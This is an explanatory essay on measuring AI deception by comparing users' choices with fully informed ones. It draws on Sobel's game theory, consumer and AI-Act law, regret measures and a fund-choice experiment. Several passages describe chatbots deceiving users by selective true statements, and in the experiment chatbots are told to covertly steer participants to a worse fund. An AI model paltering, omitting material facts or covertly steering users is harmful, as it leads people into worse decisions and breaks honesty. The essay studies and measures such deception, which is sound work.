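# Measuring AI deception by comparing users' decisions with fully informed ones

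## Judging honesty by what people decide

Decision-based evaluation measures whether an AI system misleads its users. Evaluators record what people choose after talking to the system and compare those choices with the ones the same people would have made if they had known every relevant fact. Worse choices are possible evidence that the system deceived them. Other tests of honesty examine only whether the system's statements are true or what users come to believe.

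Suppose an architecture student asks a shop's chatbot to recommend a laptop for her course, which requires a particular drafting program. The chatbot recommends laptop A and truthfully tells her that A weighs 1.1 kilograms, runs for eighteen hours on a charge and costs €100 less than laptop B. It doesn't tell her that the drafting program does not run on A's processor, although this is in the shop's product database. The student assumes that a laptop recommended for her course will run the course's software, so she buys A.

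An evaluator could score this conversation in three ways. A statement-based score compares what the system says with the facts, or with what the system believes, and here the chatbot's statements pass. A belief-based score measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation. The chatbot does badly on this score because the student is now nearly certain that her program will run on A. A decision-based score depends on what she chose, which was a machine that cannot do the job she wanted it for.

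### Lying, deception and damage

*Lying and Deception in Games*, by the economist Joel Sobel (2020), gives formal definitions that match these three levels. In Sobel's model, a Sender who knows the true state of the world sends a message to a Receiver who does not. The Receiver then makes a decision, and each gets a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that person. In an experiment the payoff is usually money, but it can stand for anything the person cares about.

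Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state. A message that means "the state is one of these" is true if the true state is among them, and it is the whole truth if it picks out only the true state. The laptop recommendation was true but not the whole truth. Whether a message is a lie doesn't depend on the listener or the speaker's goals, so even an ironic remark usually counts as one.

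Deception does depend on the listener. Write μ(· | m) for the Receiver's beliefs after message m, and θ for the true state. Message m is deceptive if the Sender could have sent some other message n, one that leaves the Receiver giving θ at least some probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1 and ρ(θ) = 0.

Here ρ is a set of beliefs that rules out the truth. The equation therefore describes the Receiver's beliefs after m as a mixture of ρ and what the Receiver would have believed after n. In the laptop case, θ is "the program does not run on A". If the chatbot had told her this, the student would have given θ a probability of 1. After the actual conversation, she gives it 0.1. Her belief therefore puts a weight of 0.1 on the informed belief and 0.9 on the false certainty that the program runs on A, so p is 0.1 and the recommendation was deceptive.

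A message is damaging if some other message would have led the Receiver to a decision with a higher payoff in the true state. Suppose that, after subtracting the price, laptop B is worth €500 to the student, and laptop A is worth €600 if the program runs on it and €100 if it does not. If she is 90% confident that the program runs on A, she expects A to be worth 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 100 = €550, so she buys it. But the program does not run, and her payoff is €100. A message that included the missing fact would have led her to buy B, for a payoff of €500.

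Each of the three can occur without the others. Sellers inflate their claims and referees overpraise job candidates, and where everyone expects this and discounts it, the claims are lies that deceive nobody. The laptop case runs the other way, with deception and no lie. (Psychologists call the use of truthful statements to deceive "paltering".)

Deception doesn't always cause harm either. With the payoffs above, the student would prefer A only if she were more than 80% sure that the program runs on it. If the chatbot had moved her from 50% to 70%, her beliefs would have become less accurate, but she would still have bought B. Some deception may even benefit the person deceived, as when a doctor withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient pain.

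Sobel's definitions also allow damage without deception, because the Receiver's response to a message need not be the best one. Suppose the chatbot discloses the problem with the processor and adds, truthfully, that the discount on A ends in ten minutes. The student panics and buys A. Nobody has deceived her, because her beliefs are accurate, but a calmer message would have left her better off. An evaluator who looked only at purchases could not distinguish her from the student who never learned about the processor.

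Sobel proves that, under certain conditions, deceiving the Receiver also leads her to a worse choice. If she always chooses what is best given her beliefs, and another message would have moved those beliefs straight towards the truth and changed her choice, then the message she heard damaged her, whatever her preferences. With only two possible states, as in the laptop case, every deceptive message has this form. With more states, beliefs can go wrong in several directions at once, so Sobel links deception to payoffs using the narrower assumption that each state has exactly one right action and every other action yields a payoff of zero.

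Sobel extended the idea in a 2024 talk at UC Irvine, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*. The abstract describes a family of definitions of deception, each paired with a class of preferences. Under each definition, behaviour is deceptive exactly when it harms anyone with the paired preferences. An evaluator who infers deception from a purchase therefore needs two further assumptions, one about what the buyer wants and one about how well she chooses.

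### The decision test in law

Consumer law has relied on a test of this kind for decades. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. The Commission held that injury exists if "consumers would have chosen differently but for the deception", and concluded that injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept". The FTC (2016) restated the materiality test in a later policy statement.

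Sobel writes that his notion of deception fits the Commission's first element but leaves out the effect on choice, while his notion of damage covers all three elements. Obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously is a lie that deceives nobody, and the Commission generally does not pursue it.

Under the 1983 statement, the Commission often presumes materiality, for instance for express claims and for information about health, safety or cost. Where it asks for evidence, a reliable consumer survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature may be enough. The statement also holds that some omissions are not deceptive even though the missing information would have benefited consumers. A seller can therefore satisfy the Commission while buyers make much worse choices than they would with all the facts.

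European law has a similar structure. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (European Union 2026, consolidated text of 27 September 2026), a trader materially distorts consumers' behaviour by appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, thereby causing the consumer "to take a ...". The directive applies the same counterfactual to misleading omissions and to misleading actions, which include presentation that deceives "even if the information is factually correct". The student's case looks like a misleading omission. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice read "transactional decision" to include any decision directly related to whether to buy, as well as the purchase itself.

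The EU carried this wording into its AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour (current text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The distortion must lead them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This harm requirement is much stricter than consumer law, and one poor choice of laptop would be unlikely to meet it.

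The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material to Article 5 but did not change point (a). Fines run up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

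The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for authorities to show a "plausible causal link" between a system's technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Nobody has to have intended the manipulation, since a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines thus focus on a system's effects on people, which an experiment can measure.

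None of these rules requires an experiment, though. The Directive's benchmark is an imagined "average consumer". Its preamble says this "is not a statistical test", and courts use their own judgement about how such a person would typically react. The rules are also vague about what "otherwise" means. It might refer to what the student would have decided if she had never opened the chat window, or if the chatbot had told her about the processor. For omissions the second reading seems more natural, because supplying the missing information is how you undo an omission. A court can leave the ambiguity unresolved, but an evaluator who wants a number has to choose one of the two comparisons.

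### Counterfactuals and baselines

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe it directly, since the student buys her laptop once, either after the conversation or without it. Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning people to groups, such as one that talks to the chatbot and one that does not. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in everything except the condition, so the difference in their average payoffs estimates the chatbot's effect on payoffs.

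The estimate is an average, so it is a poor guide to the effect on any one person. A chatbot can improve most people's choices and make a few people's much worse. Similarly, in Sobel's model, Receivers may do better overall by listening to an informative Sender, even though the Sender steers them to an inferior decision in some states.

The groups also need a baseline for comparison, and three are common. The full-information choice is what a user would choose if they knew every fact that bears on the decision. The full-information baseline uses that choice, or its payoff, as the standard for scoring actual choices. The no-contact baseline is what users choose, or earn, without talking to the AI system. The honest-message baseline is what they choose, or earn, after receiving an honest message of similar length from the same kind of system.

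These can give very different verdicts on the same chatbot. Take a large number of students with the payoffs above, and some invented purchase rates:

| Condition | Share who buy B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 100% | €500 |
| Honest message | 90% | €460 |
| No contact | 60% | €340 |
| The shop's chatbot | 30% | €220 |

The shop's chatbot leaves students €120 worse off than no contact, €240 worse off than an honest message and €280 worse off than full information. Not all of the €280 is due to deception, since even the honest message leaves students €40 worse off than full information, perhaps because some of them skim it.

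If a different chatbot instead mentions the processor problem in vague terms, 70% of students buy B and the average payoff is €380. That is €40 more than students get with no contact, €80 less than with an honest message, and €120 less than with full information. Whether this chatbot deceives anyone therefore seems to depend on which baseline is used.

Sobel argues for comparing a message with the other messages the Sender could have sent, rather than with what the Receiver believed beforehand. One of his reasons is that the second comparison can class a message as deceptive even when it has no influence on beliefs. He also points out that the two standards give different results for partial disclosure, such as the vague chatbot's. Partial disclosure improves on the Receiver's starting beliefs but is deceptive, in his sense, when the Sender could have disclosed everything. His argument supports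 using the honest-message or full-information baseline to judge honesty. The no-contact baseline is still useful for deciding whether to use the chatbot at all, which a shopper may care about more.

Even with the right baseline, a loss does not show what caused it. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines AI deception by its effects, without assuming that a system has intentions. Under this definition, a listener's bad choice counts as a result of deception only if the signal leaves her with a belief that differs from the system's own, her action is reasonable given that belief, and the action brings the system some actual or potential benefit. The survey separates deception from hallucination, in which a lack of capability leads a system to produce false or unfounded content, and the system gains nothing from the listener's response.

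The student could have had the same conversation, made the same purchase and lost €400 even if the shop's database had never recorded which programs run on A. So what must an evaluator know or assume before counting a bad decision as evidence of deception?

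## Turning a choice into a score

Before asking what caused a bad decision, an evaluator has to measure how bad it was. The basic method is to subtract the payoff of the user's choice from the payoff of a baseline choice. Decision theorists and machine-learning researchers call the difference "regret", but "decision loss" is a plainer name, since the difference has nothing to do with how anyone feels.

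### Decision loss and departure rate

Write θ for the true state, which covers every fact that bears on the decision, and u(a, θ) for the payoff that a particular user can expect from option a in that state. If she picks option a(m) after hearing message m, her decision loss against the full-information baseline is

L(m) = maxₐ u(a, θ) − u(a(m), θ).

The first term is the payoff of the user's full-information choice. For the architecture student, that choice was laptop B, worth €500 to her. She bought laptop A, worth €100 to her, so her loss was €400. The loss is never negative, because the full-information choice has the highest payoff of all the options.

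The payoffs are expected payoffs because full information doesn't include the future. A homeowner who knows everything about an insurance policy may sensibly turn it down and then lose money in a fire, even though nobody misled them. An evaluator should therefore score a choice by its average result over everything that could still happen. If nobody can calculate that average, a simulation can estimate it. *CrashGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models choose an intervention in a simulated market crash, runs every available intervention on the same eight repeats of the crash. Regret is the best average result minus the average result of the chosen intervention.

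The departure rate is the share of users whose choice differs from their full-information choice, whatever the size of the loss. The average loss equals the departure rate times the average loss among the users who depart. If a chatbot misdirects 40% of its users and each of them loses 40, its average loss is 16. If another misdirects only 5% but each of them loses 400, its average loss is 20. The second chatbot has a much lower departure rate but a slightly higher average loss. *CrashGym* draws the same distinction, explaining that a model with low average regret avoids mistakes that cause large losses but isn't necessarily right more often.

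Departure rates also stop being useful when people choose an amount, such as how much to pay into a pension, because almost everyone will miss the ideal figure by a little. The loss is still useful, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a game that Sobel and his fellow economist Vincent Crawford introduced in 1982. A language model sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number a. The receiver's payoff is −(a − ω)², so the best possible payoff is 0 and the decision loss is (a − ω)². The model's payoff is highest when the receiver picks ω + b, which gives the model a reason to exaggerate by b.

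The eight models in the study mostly reported ω + b. With b set to 0.01, 99.5% of their reports fell within 0.002 of that figure. These reports were false, but they caused almost no loss for the study's receiver, a statistical rule that had been fitted to the models' own messages and so subtracted the exaggeration. A listener who took the reports at face value would overshoot. At the largest bias in the study, 0.12, this listener's loss would be up to 0.12² = 0.0144, compared with about 0.083 for someone who heard nothing and always guessed 0.5. Decision loss therefore depends on both the message and the listener, so a message that scores zero with a wary listener can still score badly with a trusting one.

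### One chatbot and three baselines

To use another baseline, the evaluator replaces the first term of the formula. The loss against no contact is the average payoff of people who never talked to the system minus the average payoff of people who did. For the loss against an honest message, the first term is the average payoff of people who received an honest message instead. Both losses can be negative, because people can do better with the system than under either baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which proposes a formal definition of harm, also makes the baseline part of the question, because asking whether a treatment was effective makes little sense without specifying the alternative.

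Suppose a phone company's chatbot helps people choose between two plans. Plan A has the lower monthly price but charges extra for data that everybody uses. After all the charges, plan B is worth 100 to every user and plan A is worth 60. An evaluator randomly assigns a large number of people to four groups, with these invented results:

| Condition | Share who take B | Average payoff | Loss against full information |
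|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Short honest message | 90% | 96 | 4 |
| The tested chatbot | 60% | 84 | 16 |
| No contact | 50% | 80 | 20 |

The chatbot's average payoff is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. Its decision loss is 100 − 84 = 16 against full information, 96 − 84 = 12 against an honest message, and 80 − 84 = −4, a gain of 4, against no contact. The departure rate is 40% and each departure lowers the payoff by 40, so 0.4 × 40 = 16 also gives the loss against full information.

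The honest message divides the loss of 16 into two parts:

100 − 84 = (100 − 96) + (96 − 84), so 16 = 4 + 12.

Users would also lose the 4 with a short honest message, which leaves some information out, so it would be unfair to blame the chatbot for that loss. The 12 is what users lost, on average, by getting this chatbot's message instead of an honest one. Only the 12 bears on honesty, although a chatbot that was merely confused about the data charges could cause the same loss.

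The division depends on how well the honest message is written. If the evaluator wrote a clumsy one that led only 70% of users to plan B, its readers would average 88, and the same 16 would split into 12 and 4. A company could therefore make its chatbot look much more honest than it is by comparing it with a badly written message.

The table also shows the value of the information to users in the phone example, which is the 20 they gain by going from no contact to full information. They get 16 of that 20 from the honest message and 4 from the chatbot. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) makes the same comparison for charts. In one of its decision tasks, a perfectly rational person earns 1.57 million simulated dollars from prior knowledge alone and 1.77 million after reading the chart, so the chart is worth 0.20 million.

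Dividing the loss by the amount at stake makes scores from different tasks easier to compare. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models ask clarifying questions, does this with its own regret measure. A score near 0 means a model does about as well as the reference strategy, and a score near 1 means it does no better than answering immediately. If full information scores 0 and no contact scores 1 on a similar scale, the honest message scores 4/20 = 0.2 and the tested chatbot scores 16/20 = 0.8. A chatbot that led only 30% of users to plan B would score 1.4, because its users would have done better without it.

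### Deception as regret

In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) defined deception using a loss of this kind. They wanted a definition that didn't depend on whether each statement was true. Nobody can say everything about a house in one conversation, so some omissions are inevitable. A false statement can also bring a listener with mistaken beliefs closer to the truth, or lead them to act more in line with their own goals.

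In their example, Sam is selling a house to Luca and can describe features such as the number of bedrooms. Luca must decide whether to sign up for a viewing. Luca starts with prior beliefs about the house and updates them using Sam's message and a model of how Sam behaves, such as the assumption that Sam tells the truth. Luca then takes whichever action looks best under the new beliefs. If the model of Sam is wrong, Luca may draw the wrong conclusions from the message.

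For Sam, the conversation is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. The state includes the facts about the house, Luca's beliefs, and Luca's assumptions about Sam. Sam's actions are messages, and Sam observes only what Luca does in response. Sam's reward can depend on that response, so Sam may gain by deceiving Luca.

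The measure of deception compares Luca's rewards with and without Sam's messages. In simplified notation, with r for Luca's reward in the true state and the sums running over the steps of the interaction, the printed formula is

Regret = Σ E[r, acting on beliefs after the messages] − Σ E[r, acting on prior beliefs].

The second sum is a baseline in which Luca never interacts with Sam. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that deception has occurred if Luca would have been better off in that case.

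The printed formula has the wrong sign for this purpose. If Sam's messages reduce Luca's reward, the first sum is smaller than the second and the regret is negative. But the text calls the speaker deceptive when regret is positive and altruistic when it is negative, so applying the formula as printed would label harmful speakers altruistic and helpful ones deceptive. The verbal definition makes the intended sign fairly clear, and *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) also describes the measure as the regret a listener incurs by listening. Swapping the two sums fixes the problem.

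With the sign corrected, the phone company's chatbot has a regret of −4 and counts as altruistic, even though its users end up 12 worse off than they would after an honest message. The result also depends on how much the users knew beforehand. If 70% of them would have picked plan B on their own, for an average of 88, and only 60% picked it after using the chatbot, the chatbot would have a regret of 4 and count as deceptive. A seller with badly informed customers can therefore hide a lot without counting as deceptive. Sobel raises a similar objection to using prior beliefs as the standard.

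The no-contact baseline has some merit, however. Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to avoid counting speakers as deceptive when they have no way to convey everything, and nearly all such speakers would count as deceptive under a full-information baseline. Using an honest message of similar length as the baseline would also solve that problem, without giving speakers credit for sharing only the convenient facts.

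Abdulhai and colleagues leave open what the listener's reward should include. It can be the task reward, meaning the payoff from what the listener does, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. They tested both against the judgement of fifty people, who read interactions from three scenarios: bargaining over a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between two colleagues. Each person rated the deceptiveness of ten interactions per scenario from 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings in all. The formal model chose what the speaker would convey, and a language model turned it into natural sentences. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

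| Scenario | Task payoff | Belief | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The other two language models compared, LLaMa and Google Bard, never scored above 0.11. These systems are all old now, so their low scores are weak evidence about current ones.

In every scenario, the belief measure matched people's ratings better than the payoff measure did. For housing, belief accounted for about 45% of the variation in ratings and payoff for about 12% (the squared correlations). When people call a conversation deceptive, they seem to have false beliefs in mind more than bad outcomes. This is evidence against defining deception as decision loss, but weaker evidence against using decision loss to measure it, because the raters were judging conversations between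 others and had no decision of their own to get wrong.

The combined measure did best, which was partly to be expected because Abdulhai and colleagues used regression to find the mix of payoff and belief that best fitted the ratings. A mix chosen this way can hardly do worse than payoff or belief alone on the same data. The three-page paper gives no margins of error and reports no check on new ratings. The gain for housing was small, from 0.67 to 0.70. The larger gains for nutrition and small talk are better evidence that including payoff improves on belief alone.

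A later paper uses a similar name for something else. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, cite the 2024 definition, but their "deceptive regret" adds up how far the listener's beliefs move at each turn, whether towards the truth or away from it. It involves no payoffs at all. (Their preferred measure, belief misalignment, is a belief-based score.)

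### A victim who cannot see the bluff

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) starts from full information instead. Its framework, ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), deals with players who reason about each other to different depths. A shallow player may assume that its opponent has fixed habits, while a deeper player works out what the shallow one will believe and exploits it. The shallow player cannot represent such an opponent, so it cannot work out what is going on.

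They describe regret as the difference between the value of the victim's action, given what the victim knows, and the value of the best decision under full information. Their calculation instead compares the victim with the same player reasoning two levels deeper, which is enough to see through the bluff. In their games the opponent's type is the main thing the victim doesn't know, so the two standards should be close. They could differ for a phone plan, because reasoning about a salesperson doesn't reveal the exact data charges. Alon and colleagues subtract the informed payoff from the victim's payoff, so losses are negative. Unlike in the 2024 definition, their text and formula agree.

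One of their simulations is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Some senders make random offers, while others start close to zero and offer more after a refusal. A deceptive sender opens with a fairly generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random. Since refusing a random sender doesn't raise later offers, the receiver now accepts every offer, and the sender cuts them sharply. On average, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

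The victim never finds out what a deeper reasoner would have earned, so Alon and colleagues approximate regret by the reward the victim received minus the reward the victim expected. The victim can calculate this difference, but it measures disappointment, which can differ from loss. The architecture student expected €550 from laptop A and got €100, so her disappointment is €450 and her decision loss is €400. Now suppose a phone customer knows exactly what plan A is worth but never hears about plan B. She expects 60 and gets 60, so she isn't disappointed, but her decision loss is 40. An evaluator who relied on disappointment would catch false promises but not failures to mention better alternatives.

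### The omniscient observer

*Formalizing Deception*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, also bases its definition on decisions but applies it to individual pieces of evidence. In its example, Alice, a police officer, interrogates Bob and must either convict him or let him go. She gets a payoff of 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one. Bob wants to go free whether or not he is guilty. The post adds an imaginary observer, Judy, who shares Alice's goal but knows whether Bob is guilty and how every observation affects Alice's decision. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would rather have Alice forget it before deciding.

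Suppose Bob is guilty and a smooth alibi lowers the chance that Alice convicts him from 70% to 40%. Her expected payoff falls from 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so Judy would delete the alibi. The baseline is the same interrogation without the parts Judy deletes, and it becomes a no-contact baseline if she deletes everything.

The author acknowledges that the method can give odd results. If Alice decides more or less at random, Judy's labels are random too, because they depend entirely on how the evidence affects Alice. If Bob is innocent and truthfully admits to being the last person seen with the victim, his answer may count as deceptive. If he instead invents an alibi that convinces Alice, the lie doesn't count as deceptive, because it helped her reach the right verdict.

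Labels for single observations also don't determine the label for the whole conversation. A train ticket and a blurry photograph might each mean nothing to Alice but together look like an alibi, so the pair is deceptive even though neither item is on its own. Conversely, two friends might each give Bob a convincing alibi, but in different towns, so Alice believes neither once she hears both. This is a reason to score whole chatbot conversations rather than divide the loss among sentences.

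The author defends the definition on the grounds that Alice cares more about avoiding the wrong decision than about having an accurate picture of the world. The author also expects the oddities to matter less when the decision-maker is competent, as in a poker game between good players. One reader replied with the example of a woman who believes there is an invisible dragon in her garage. Someone tells her, falsely, that dragons cannot stand the smell of motor oil. She remembers the puddle of oil under her car and stops believing in the dragon. The lie leaves her better informed, so the definition does not count it as deceptive, and she has no way to express a wish never to hear lies, even useful ones. Another reader suggested that "deceptive" has two senses, one for information that leads people to false beliefs and one for acts intended to do so, and doubted that a single formula could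 cover both.

I think the readers are right about the word.

### Adding up across users

Because these scores are averages, gains for some users can cancel out losses for others. The phone company's chatbot raised the share of users choosing plan B from 50% to 60%. It may have moved 10% of users from A to B and affected nobody else, or it may have moved 50% from A to B and 40% from B to A. The average gain is 4 either way, but in the second case the chatbot made 40% of users worse off. Gains and losses can't cancel out when users' choices are compared with fully informed ones, because nobody can do better than their own best option.

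Even a perfect experiment cannot settle which story is true, but it can set limits. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible ones. If p₀ is the share who choose correctly under the baseline and p₁ the share who do so with the chatbot, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share made worse off ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

For the phone chatbot, between 0% and 40% of users are therefore worse off than with no contact, and between 30% and 40% are worse off than with the honest message. Compared with full information, the lower and upper limits are both 40%, the departure rate.

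Kallus shows that information about the users can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are experienced customers, and the chatbot lowers the share of this group choosing plan B from 80% to 40%. Among the beginners, it raises the share from 20% to 80%. The overall shares are still 50% without the chatbot and 60% with it, but the chatbot must have harmed at least 40% of the experienced customers, or 20% of all users. An evaluator who looked only at the average gain of 4 would miss these users.

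Counting the people made worse off can rank three options in a circle, partly because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example about tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Average payoffs cannot produce such a circle. If the six possible outcomes in the example are worth 1 to 6 points from worst to best, all three options average 3.5. The average loss is therefore the safer guide for choosing between chatbots, with the head count as a warning that the average may hide serious harm to some users.

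Averaging losses across users requires payoffs that mean the same thing for everyone. If the evaluator asks users to rate their plans and one user's scale is ten times wider than the others', her loss counts ten times as much. Measuring payoffs in money avoids this problem, but losing €40 matters more to a student than to a surgeon, and an average in euros treats the two losses as equal.

One way around this is to divide each user's loss by the difference between her best and worst options, which puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. But with two plans, every wrong choice scores 1 and every right choice scores 0, however much money is involved, so the average equals the departure rate.

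## Tasks built so that one option is known to be better

The loss formulas require a payoff for every option, and the payoffs in the laptop and phone examples were invented. In a real evaluation, the evaluator has to establish what each option is worth to each user. Asking users is risky because people misjudge what they want, and a persuasive chatbot may already have influenced their answers. The evaluator can avoid this problem by designing a task whose rules determine which option is better.

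The cleanest design includes a dominated option, which pays less than another option in every possible outcome. Anyone who prefers more money to less should reject it, however they feel about risk. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran an online experiment in which participants chose between two investment funds, one of which was certain to pay less than the other. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that recommended the worse fund.

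### Two funds with one right answer

Each participant received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. At the start, they chose how much to invest in a fictional share index every period, between 15 and 100 units. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, and these changes compounded.

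Participants then chose which of two funds would hold their investment. Both funds tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. One, the 9% fund, charged a commission of 2 units on each contribution and 9% of the final value. The other, the 3% fund, charged 6 units on each contribution and 3% of the final value.

Write β for the commission, α for the percentage fee and mₜ for what the index does to an investment in period t, which is to multiply it by 1.3 or 0.9. A contribution grows by every multiplier from its own period to the sixth, so the fund pays out

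R = (x − β)(1 − α) · G, where G = m₁m₂m₃m₄m₅m₆ + m₂m₃m₄m₅m₆ + … + m₆.

The growth factor G is the same for both funds because they track the same index. Whatever the index does, the fund with the larger value of (x − β)(1 − α) therefore pays more. The 9% fund is better when

0.91(x − 2) > 0.97(x − 6)
0.91x − 1.82 > 0.97x − 5.82
4 > 0.06x
x < 66.7.

Contributions were whole numbers, so the 9% fund was better for anyone who contributed 66 units or less, and the 3% fund was better for everyone else.

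Attitudes to risk don't affect this ranking, because the two funds rise and fall together and the better one finishes ahead in all 64 possible histories of the index. The choice between savings and shares does depend on attitudes to risk. A cautious person may sensibly prefer a savings account to shares with a higher average return, and an evaluator who called that a mistake would be imposing their own preference. Cautious participants could still keep most of their money in savings, but they made that decision before they saw the exact fees or met an adviser, and they couldn't change it afterwards. The advice could therefore affect only the choice between the two funds, which had a right answer.

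Greubel and colleagues also gave the funds invented names, TurquoiseLake and Bellerophon, meant to recall the real companies BlackRock and Vanguard. They randomly matched names to fees for each participant, so a preference for one name could not favour the lower-fee or the higher-fee fund overall.

Each fund was cheaper on one of the two fees, so the better choice wasn't obvious. Herweg called this an "apparent trade-off" in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). Participants could compare the funds by dividing each commission by the contribution and adding the percentage fee. For a contribution of 45 units, this gives 9% + 2/45, or about 13.4%, for the 9% fund and 3% + 6/45, or about 16.3%, for the 3% fund. With these particular fees, the fund with the lower total is always better.

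### Advice for and against the better fund

Three hundred participants chose a fund without advice. Another 600 talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, whose instructions included the participant's contribution and both sets of fees. The fund the chatbot promoted was chosen at random. If a participant seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation, the chatbot was to "subtly steer them" towards that fund without mentioning that it had a commitment. It wasn't given any particular arguments to use.

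Before blaming a chatbot's motives or instructions for bad advice, an evaluator should check that it could have given good advice. Greubel and colleagues replaced the instruction to promote a fund with a neutral request to identify the better one for 1,000 randomly drawn contributions. The model picked the right fund 99% of the time, so confusion about the fees is unlikely to explain its bad recommendations.

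Another 600 participants used the same chatbot but learned that their bank provided it, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus if they chose a particular fund. They didn't know which fund. A further 600 chatted with a human lay adviser, who earned £2.50 if the participant chose a randomly assigned fund, and 200 talked to people who reported working as financial advisers. The total sample was 3,700 people, including the advisers and the "banks".

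Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Telling participants about the bank's interest had no detectable effect. The chatbots moved people further than lay advisers did in both directions. Professionals promoting the worse fund did almost as much harm as the chatbots, but there were too few professionals to establish a difference.

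In about 91% of the chatbot conversations, the chatbot used the fees as an argument. Since each fund was cheaper on one fee, a chatbot could argue for the worse fund using true statements, much as the shop's chatbot did for laptop A. Participants' satisfaction ratings would have given little warning that a chatbot was promoting the worse fund. On a five-point scale, people rated the neutrally presented chatbot's advice 3.75 on average when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

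### Three readings of 34.4%

When the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse fund, 34.4% of participants chose the better one. With full information, everybody who wanted more money would have chosen the better fund, so this result is 65.6 percentage points below the full-information baseline. It is also 29.3 points below the no-contact baseline of 63.7%. The study didn't include a purely honest message, but the same chatbot promoting the better fund is a reasonable substitute. In that condition 87.2% chose the better fund, which is 52.8 points higher.

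The 65.6-point gap includes the 36.3% of people who chose the worse fund without any advice. They had both sets of fees in front of them but hadn't worked out what the fees implied. Full information in this task therefore has to include the correct calculation as well as the facts.

Even with good advice, 12.8% of participants ended up with the worse fund. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, where participants made a series of personal-finance decisions with AI advice that was always right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on.

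The 52.8 points are a better guide to what the chatbot did, but they measure steering, which is only indirect evidence of dishonesty. The chatbot that promoted the better fund was also told to steer people and to hide that it was doing so. A chatbot that was free to show its calculations might have persuaded more or fewer people.

The comparison does have a statistical advantage, because the fund that the chatbot promoted was chosen at random. In contrast, Greubel and colleagues ran the advice and no-advice groups one after another, on different days, and the groups differed somewhat. For example, about 38% of the no-advice group came from Africa, compared with 30% of those who used the neutrally presented chatbot. These differences probably don't matter much here, since adjusting for them changed the estimated harm against no advice only from 29.3 to 30.2 points.

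The choice of baseline matters more when the participants are split by contribution. Without advice, 87.7% of those who contributed at least 67 units chose the better fund, compared with only 28.1% of those who contributed less. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may simply have looked for the lower percentage fee, which is the right rule only for large contributions. The table shows the results when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse fund.

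| | Contribution of 66 or less | Contribution of 67 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better fund | 15.8% | 48.4% |
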